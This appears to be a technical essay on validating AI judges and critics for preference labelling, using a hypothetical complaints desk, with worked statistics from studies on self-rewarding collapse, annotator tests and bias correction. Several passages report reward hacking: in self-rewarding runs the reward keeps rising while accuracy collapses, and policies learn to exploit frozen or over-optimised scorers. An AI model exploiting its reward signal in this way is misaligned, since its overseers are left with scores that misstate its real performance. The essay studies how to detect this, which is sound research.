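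Small models have become worse within a few rounds of training on their own labels. In *CREAM* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2024), a self-rewarding Llama 2 model with about 7 billion parameters averaged 49.4% on five question-answering tests before the first round, 48.0% after it and 40.1% after the second. The same model reached 59.4% when an external reward model and the correct answers supplied the labels, so the self-made labels caused the decline. A stronger Llama 3 model hardly changed, scoring 80.2% before the first round, 81.0% after it and 80.7% after the second.

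Studies from 2025 and 2026 have followed longer runs, mostly on problems with known answers, so that researchers could compare the model's own reward with its actual accuracy. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), accuracy on new problems collapsed just as the reward for agreeing with the majority jumped. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review, describes a majority-vote run in which the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 steps while the reward kept rising. In another run, the model's accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%.

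Self-training can also reduce the variety of a model's answers. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) had a separate reward model pick the best of 32 answers to each problem. Accuracy fell from 60.3% to 52.6% after self-training, and it fell in all six runs. A bonus for exploration recovered about half the lost accuracy.

The review also reports that majority-vote training raised one model's score on a mathematics competition from 12.9 to 40.2, and that the method tends to help on small sets of problems. In *RLSR* (2025), a model judged by an unchanging copy of itself improved to 43% on a set of integration problems, then levelled off. But freezing the judge doesn't reliably prevent exploitation. In one case the review describes, the policy learned to exploit a frozen scorer sooner than one that changed with the policy.

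Outside information helps more consistently. Tan and colleagues took the vote across several different models, improved on the best self-rewarding method by 6.2%, and came within 3.6% of training on checked answers. In one study covered by *Checking the Checkers*, obtaining correct labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse, but only when the researchers targeted specific problems instead of choosing them at random.

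An annotation loop that keeps the critic's confident labels without human review is partly self-rewarding. How quickly an error would spread depends on how many human labels contradict it.

### Comparing old pairs again

To separate these causes, the desk needs records and a fixed set of old pairs. Each label should carry its date, the annotator's name, the version of the guidelines and the version of the policy that wrote the drafts.

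Suppose the desk fits a critic in January and holds out 200 January pairs from training. The critic matches staff on 75% of them. In June, the same critic matches staff on only 60% of new pairs. The policy may now write letters that the critic can't judge, or staff may want something different.

The desk asks staff to compare the 200 January pairs again without seeing the old labels. The letters and the critic are exactly as they were, so a clear drop in the critic's accuracy on these pairs must come from the people. The results might look like this:

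| Measure | Only the policy changed | Only the standard changed | Both changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic's accuracy, January pairs and January labels | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Critic's accuracy, January pairs and June labels | 74% | 61% | 68% |
| Critic's accuracy, June pairs and June labels | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Agreement between January and June labels | 79% | 62% | 70% |

If only the policy has changed, the desk can keep its old labels and add comparisons of the new letters. If the standard has changed, staff should replace or remove the old labels that no longer hold before adding new ones, because otherwise the critic would be trained on contradictory choices.

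The agreement figures need a baseline, because people don't fully agree with themselves even after a few days. The desk could have measured that baseline in January by repeating some pairs within the week. If staff gave the same answer 80% of the time then, 62% agreement in June is a sign of change, but 79% is not. The whole check costs $200, and with 200 pairs the 62% has a margin of about 7 points either way.

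Annotators who worked in both months can help explain a change in the labels. If they repeat 79% of their own January choices while new annotators match only 55% of the January labels, the cause is the change of staff. If the returning annotators' choices have changed too, the dates on their labels show whether the shift began with a new guideline or built up slowly. Having them judge some pairs under the old guideline would show whether the shift came from the new guideline or from a change in their taste.

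The policy's influence on raters is the hardest cause to isolate. The desk could compare clerks who read the policy's letters every day with colleagues who labelled in January but have since worked elsewhere. If customers supply the ratings, the desk could ask some of them to rate again a week later, when they know whether the parcel came.

Old pairs can't reveal a new standard for something they don't contain, such as an offer to phone the customer, so the desk should add recent pairs to the fixed set from time to time and keep the old ones.

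The same check can expose an unstable self-rewarding critic. Wang, He and colleagues had successive versions of their Llama 3 model rank the same answers. With ordinary self-rewarding, a version and its predecessor ordered only 39% of pairs the same way after the first round and 46% after the second, both below the 50% expected by chance. Their method, which relies less on the labels when the two versions disagree, raised these figures to 73% and 92%. The model's average score on the five tests also rose, to 83.4%. But two versions can agree because both make the same mistake, so the fixed set still needs labels from people.

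## Testing a critic against annotators without ground truth

Once staff have labelled a set of pairs, the desk can use their labels to decide whether the critic may replace an annotator and, if not, what to do with the critic's labels. A critic with a large but steady bias would be a poor replacement, but its labels can still help estimate how often a new policy's letters beat the old ones.

### Comparing the critic with one annotator at a time

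The usual check is how often the critic matches the majority vote, but this has no obvious pass mark. A critic that matches the majority on 79% of pairs may be better or worse than hiring another clerk, depending on how well the clerks match each other. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a test that gives a yes or a no. It needs at least three annotators and usually 50 to 100 items:

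1. Leave out one annotator.
2. For each item, work out what share of the remaining annotators the critic agrees with, and what share the left-out annotator agrees with. The higher share wins the item, and equal shares count as a win for both.
3. Subtract the critic's proportion of wins from the annotator's.
4. Test whether this difference is reliably smaller than ε, an allowance for the extra cost and effort of using people.
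5. Repeat for every annotator, and correct for having run several tests.
6. The critic passes if it wins against at least half of the annotators.

Suppose three clerks, Amy, Ben and Cath, each judge the same 100 pairs and may not call a tie. All three agree on 70 pairs, and the critic's choice differs from theirs on 12 of those. Of the other 30, Amy is in the minority on 18, Ben on 7 and Cath on 5. The critic's choice matches the majority's on 14, 5 and 2 of these respectively.

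With Amy left out, she does better than the critic only on the 12 pairs where it contradicted everyone. The critic does better than Amy only on the 14 where it joined Ben and Cath against her. On every other pair they come out level, either because they made the same choice or because Ben and Cath disagreed, so that any choice matches one of them. With ε at 0.15, the results are:

| Clerk left out | Pairs where clerk did better | Pairs where critic did better | Difference | p-value |
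|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amy | 12 | 14 | −0.02 | 0.0006 |
| Ben | 12 | 5 | 0.07 | 0.026 |
| Cath | 12 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.085 |

The p-value is the chance of a result at least this favourable to the critic if its true disadvantage were 0.15. Without a correction for multiple tests, the p-values for Amy and Ben are both below the usual limit of 0.05, so the critic would pass with two wins out of three. But running three tests makes at least one false win more likely. Calderon and colleagues use the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction, which here lowers the limits to 0.009, 0.018 and 0.027 for the smallest, middle and largest p-values. Only the win against Amy remains, so the critic fails.

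The choice of ε matters even more. Calderon and colleagues use 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled workers and 0.1 for crowd workers. On these votes, the critic beats all three clerks at 0.2 and none at 0.1. The desk should therefore choose ε before anyone sees the results.

To rank several critics, Calderon and colleagues suggest using the average proportion of items on which a critic does at least as well as the left-out annotator. The critic in this example scores 0.88, but a coin toss would score about 0.65 because ties count as wins.

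### How language models did on the test

Calderon and colleagues ran the test on ten datasets with six language models from 2024 or earlier and several ways of prompting them. At least one model passed on nine of the datasets. The exception was MT-Bench, where experts compare two conversations with chatbots, which is the closest of the ten to a critic's work in an annotation loop. GPT-4o matched the majority there 68% of the time, and the experts agreed with each other 66% of the time, but with a plain prompt GPT-4o won against none of the experts. MT-Bench has only 120 comparisons with about two experts on each, so a model could fail simply for lack of data. Current models may also do better.

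On a set of summary ratings, no model passed with a plain prompt, but two reached the pass mark on average when the prompt included four rated examples. Asking the models to reason before answering lowered their performance in 45% of cases.

Passing on one quality also didn't mean a model would pass on others. When the task was to describe skin lesions, all the models passed the questions about colour but struggled with those about shape. When it was to assess emotional support for queer teenagers, all of them passed on sensitivity, but none passed on four of the other nine qualities. If the complaints desk asks staff about both tone and whether the letter offers a suitable remedy, it should test its critic on each separately.

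### What a pass leaves open

A critic can agree with annotators and still be wrong. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for choices between options, the ideal judge under their test always predicts the majority vote. If all three clerks prefer a letter that gives the wrong delivery date, and the critic prefers the one with the right date, the pair counts against the critic. The test suits qualities for which the annotators' opinion is the standard, such as tone, much better than facts they might get wrong.

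A critic can also beat annotators because they chose carelessly. Calderon and colleagues ask researchers to report how well the annotators agreed. If agreement is low, they advise labelling more items and setting ε below 0.1. Disagreement can also make it harder for the critic to pass the test, because when the remaining annotators are inconsistent, it is hard to show that either the critic or the annotator left out matches them better.

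For an annotation loop, the test's most serious limit is that it uses a fixed set of items. A critic that passes on the starting policy's letters may still fail on letters from a policy later trained to maximise the critic's score, because over-optimisation produces letters on which it and the clerks are likely to disagree. The desk would have to repeat the test on each new policy's letters. With three clerks each comparing 100 pairs at $1 per comparison, that costs $300 a round.

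### Pairs with more than one defensible answer

The test also treats each choice as the only answer the annotator would accept. On many pairs, the annotator would accept either answer and picks one because the form requires it. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) shows that such pairs can lead a project to choose the wrong judge, because people and language models may differ in how they choose when forced to pick between two reasonable answers.

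Take 100 pairs, of which 60 have one defensible answer and 40 have two. On the 40 open pairs, staff pick the shorter letter 36 times out of habit. One critic also always picks the shorter letter on open pairs, and another always picks the longer one:

| Critic | Matches on 60 clear pairs | Matches on 40 open pairs | Agreement with staff | Indefensible choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picks shorter letters | 45 | 36 | 81% | 15 |
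| Picks longer letters | 57 | 4 | 61% | 3 |

Going by agreement, the desk would take the first critic, which makes five times as many choices that staff would call wrong.

The remedy is to let raters mark every answer they consider reasonable. Guerdan and colleagues call the marked answers a *response set*. Someone who would accept either letter then marks both, and the critic gets credit for either choice. The final version of the work, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, compared the two ways of asking on 11 rating tasks with 9 commercial language models. The judges that looked best on forced choices performed as much as 31% worse than the judges picked with response sets. The gap was usually smaller than that, and it would shrink on tasks where most items have a single good answer.

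A response set doesn't help a judge that is wrong on clear items. It also requires annotators to be honest about what they would accept, and one in a hurry could mark both letters every time.

### Why agreement doesn't guarantee a good estimate

In many cases, the desk may only want to know how often the new policy's letters beat the old policy's, not whether the critic is right about a particular letter. The direction of the critic's mistakes then matters more than their number.

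In a small check in *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), four annotators and a language model graded a chatbot's answers. On the 35 complete answers with a clear majority, the model matched that majority 83% of the time, with a kappa of 0.70. The annotators matched each other 78% of the time, with a kappa of 0.63. By these figures the model was as good as another annotator. But it disagreed with the majority on six answers, and in almost every case it called the answer incorrect when the majority had called it correct. Its estimate of how often the chatbot was right would therefore have been up to 17 percentage points too low.

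*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that a judge can rank two models in the wrong order at any level of agreement short of perfect. If a judge agrees with the true scores a fraction r of the time, its estimate of a model's average score can be off by 1 − r in either direction, except when the true average is extreme. The estimates for two models can be off in opposite directions, so 90% agreement guarantees the right order only if the models' true averages are more than 20 points apart. For models a couple of points apart, agreement would need to be above 99%.

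One demonstration of the problem uses MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, with GPT-4's answers, 84% of which are correct, as the answer key. The models to be ranked were Claude Sonnet and hypothetical versions of it with some wrong answers corrected. The ranking was badly wrong because whenever a version corrected an answer that GPT-4 had also got wrong, the key marked the correction as a mistake, which made the better versions seem worse.

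### Correcting the critic's estimate

*Prediction-powered inference*, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a small number of human labels to measure the critic's bias and then subtracts it. Say the critic compares 10,000 pairs, each with one letter from the new policy and one from the old, and the new policy wins 62% of them. On another 200 pairs, staff judge the letters as well. There the critic gives the new policy a win rate of 60%, and staff give it 54%. The critic was 6 points too generous on the pairs where the desk can check, so the corrected estimate is

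0.62 + (0.54 − 0.60) = 0.56.

The estimate is unbiased, meaning that over many repetitions it would average out at the win rate staff would have given, however bad the critic is. A bad critic only makes it less precise. The variance is

Var(critic's labels)/N + Var(human label − critic's label)/n,

where N is 10,000 and n is 200. Since N is large, nearly all the uncertainty comes from the second term, which is small only if the critic and staff mostly agree pair by pair.

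If the critic disagrees with staff too often, the corrected estimate can be less precise than the human labels alone. Dorner and colleagues describe a standard fix, which is to take a weighted average of the corrected estimate and the plain human one, with the weight chosen to make the variance as small as possible. If the critic and staff agreed on 160 of the 200 pairs, the best weight for the corrected estimate is about 0.6, and the results are:

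| Estimate | Win rate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Critic alone | 0.62 | ±0.010 |
| Staff alone | 0.54 | ±0.069 |
| Corrected | 0.56 | ±0.062 |
| Weighted average | 0.55 | ±0.056 |

The critic's own figure has the narrowest margin of error, but that margin covers only chance, not bias, and the figure is probably the furthest from the truth. The weighted average is about as precise as 308 human labels, so the 10,000 critic labels added about as much precision as 108 more human labels, which would cost $108 at the desk's prices.

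The correction requires drawing the 200 pairs at random from the same letters as the 10,000. This rules out pairs chosen because the critic was uncertain about them, as well as labels on letters from an earlier policy.

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) measured how often corrected tests find a difference where there is none, using simulated judges and four sets of real judgements, one of which compared chatbots. The simulations included cases with as few as 15 human labels. On the real data, the false alarm rate stayed at the intended level.

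Like the random audit, the correction can't reveal the staff's own mistakes. Guerdan and colleagues point out that it also inherits the problem of forced choices on open items.

### How many labels a critic can save

The gain from 200 labels to 308 may seem poor for a critic that agrees with staff 80% of the time, but no method of this kind could do much better. Dorner and colleagues prove that the best possible saving depends only on the correlation ρ between the critic's verdicts and the human ones. With unlimited critic labels, each human label counts for

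1 / (1 − ρ²)

labels. When both sides give the new policy about half the wins, and the critic's mistakes favour neither policy, ρ is twice the agreement rate minus 1. The formula then gives:

| Agreement with human labels | Correlation | Each human label counts for |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 0.3 | 1.1 |
| 75% | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| 80% | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| 85% | 0.7 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 0.8 | 2.8 |
| 95% | 0.9 | 5.3 |

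Dorner and colleagues' best-known result concerns new models that may be better than any available judge. If the judge is no more accurate at the task than the model it evaluates, no unbiased correction can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half, however many judge labels there are. The proof assumes that both the true scores and the judge's scores are yes or no, and that the human labels come from a random sample. A slightly weaker version covers judges that give graded scores. On MMLU and MT-Bench, they saw larger reductions only when the strongest models of the time judged much weaker ones.

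It is easy to tell which of two models is more accurate on an exam, but much harder to tell which writes better complaint letters. The table is a better guide for tasks like the letters, and its figures are discouraging because disagreement between annotators limits how often even the best possible critic can match their labels. On the Reddit summaries, where that limit is somewhere between 72% and 83%, such a critic would make each human label count as only 1.2 to 1.8 labels. These limits apply to measuring a policy, where the estimate has to be unbiased, and don't rule out the much larger savings that researchers report for training.

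One way around the limit is to stop requiring an unbiased estimate. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) estimates how strongly a judge's scores correlate with people's when there is money to label only a few items. The method draws 20 random subsets of the size the budget allows and computes the judge's correlation with several other language models, which have scored every item, on each subset. People then label the subset where this correlation is closest to its value on the whole collection. The hope is that the judge's correlation with people on that subset will also be close to its value on the whole collection.

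Over 15 datasets, the method's average error was 18.7% lower than with random subsets, and it needed 32.5% fewer human labels to reach the same error. The advantage was smaller when the goal was only to check whether a judge was above some minimum standard. The method also relies on other models to identify what is typical, and language models share many of their mistakes. A team that has to defend its figures to others may prefer a random sample, even with a wider margin of error.

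### Modelling the judge's mistakes

Prediction-powered inference doesn't distinguish between kinds of mistake. For a yes-or-no question, such as whether a letter makes a promise the company can't keep, there are two that matter. The judge may miss bad letters, and it may flag good ones. If it flags a share TPR (the *true positive rate*) of bad letters and a share FPR (the *false positive rate*) of good ones, then a policy with a failure rate of θ gets a flagged share of

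FPR + (TPR − FPR) × θ.

*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses this to test whether a failure rate is safely below a limit. Suppose the desk releases a policy only if it is confident that fewer than 10% of the policy's letters are bad. The desk's judge catches 80% of bad letters and wrongly flags 10% of good ones, so at the limit it would flag 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.1, or 17% of letters. The share it actually flags must be far enough below 17% that chance is unlikely to explain the gap, given the uncertainty from sampling letters and from estimating the judge's two rates.

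The second kind of luck turns out to dominate. If 10,000 letters have judge labels and 200 also have staff labels, 20 of them bad, the rate at which the judge catches bad letters rests on just 20 examples. By Feng and colleagues' formula, and with a 5% risk of wrongly passing a policy at the limit, a policy has an even chance of passing at these true failure rates:

| Test | True failure rate with an even chance of passing |
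|---|---|
| 200 staff labels only | 6.5% |
| Judge, with its rates estimated from the 200 labels | 4.8% |
| Same judge, if its rates were known exactly | 9.1% |
| Judge that catches 95% and wrongly flags 2%, rates estimated | 8.0% |

With the first judge, the desk would do better to use only its 200 human labels and ignore the 10,000 extra ones. Feng and colleagues derive how good a judge has to be before it helps, and they call the loss from not knowing its rates the "Oracle Gap". They concede that versions of prediction-powered inference detect safe models more often than their test does. But their method also shows how a judge fails, so if the desk learns that its judge misses bad letters, it can look for one that doesn't.

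Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, try to narrow the gap by estimating the failure rate and the judge's two rates together, while keeping each of the judge's rates within limits set by the human labels. If the judge caught 16 of 20 bad letters, the method allows a true positive rate between about 67% and 87%, the range that holds the true value with 75% probability. More labels narrow the range.

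The average squared error was up to about 9% lower than with methods that treat all letters alike, including prediction-powered inference. When the researchers also grouped the items by the judge's confidence and estimated its rates separately for each group, the error was up to about 30% lower than with the best alternative. The gains were largest when human labels were scarce. The method introduces some bias whenever the true rate lies outside its range, which can happen one time in four with a 75% range. The limits on the judge's rates apply only to letters like those that staff have labelled, so they may not hold once a policy has trained against the judge.

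### When a length bias can't be found

Many teams would rather remove a judge's bias than measure its effect. A popular method adds a term for length to the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A preferred) = σ(q_A − q_B + c(x_A − x_B) + k),

where q is a letter's quality, x its length, c the judge's taste for length and k its preference for whichever letter comes first. The team fits everything to the judge's comparisons and ranks the letters by q alone.

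Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, prove that comparisons can't separate q from c. Suppose a judge picks a long explanation over a short apology 73% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of 1. If long letters have x = 1 and short ones x = 0, all of these would produce that result:

| Explanation's quality minus apology's | Taste for length, c | Total gap |
|---|---|---|
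| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| −1 | 2 | 1 |

When annotators favour long letters, those letters may be better than the short ones, equal to them or worse, depending on c, the bonus annotators give for length. Comparing more letters doesn't help determine c, because raising it by any amount and lowering the quality of every long letter by the same amount leaves all the predictions unchanged. On 48 sets of real judgements, every value of c fitted the data equally well, even with 26 times as many comparisons. Position bias can be separated from quality because the same two letters can be shown in either order.

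Software still returns a value for c because the usual fitting methods favour small parameters. Xu, Zeng and colleagues show that favouring them amounts to assuming that quality and length are unrelated. If longer letters tend to be better, the correction underestimates their quality.

This explains why the correction has a mixed record. It improved rankings on LLMBar, a test whose worse answers are designed to look attractive. It made rankings worse on SummEval, a set of rated summaries, and on Nectar, a set of ranked chatbot answers. In simulations, it stopped helping once the correlation between quality and length reached a threshold, which ranged from 0.22 to 0.60 depending on the set-up.

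The gains also depended on the judge. Xu, Zeng and colleagues built sets of 30 answers from true and false statements, so they knew which five were best, and added empty elaboration to some answers regardless of quality. With Llama 3.1 8B as the judge, the correction raised the share of the best five answers found from 50% to 82%. The strongest of the fifteen judges had little bias to correct and gained nothing. For a simulated judge with no bias, the correction lowered the share from 86% to 79%.

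One of two ways to get the missing information is to collect trusted labels for at least ten items and apply the correction only if it brings the ranking closer to those labels. In 6,000 trial decisions, no harmful correction passed this check, but the trials overlapped enough that the true rate could be as high as 6%.

The other is to show the judge the same content at two lengths, much as Soumik did by expanding answers. Both versions have the same q, so the judge's comparisons between them give an estimate of c, as long as the padding adds nothing useful.
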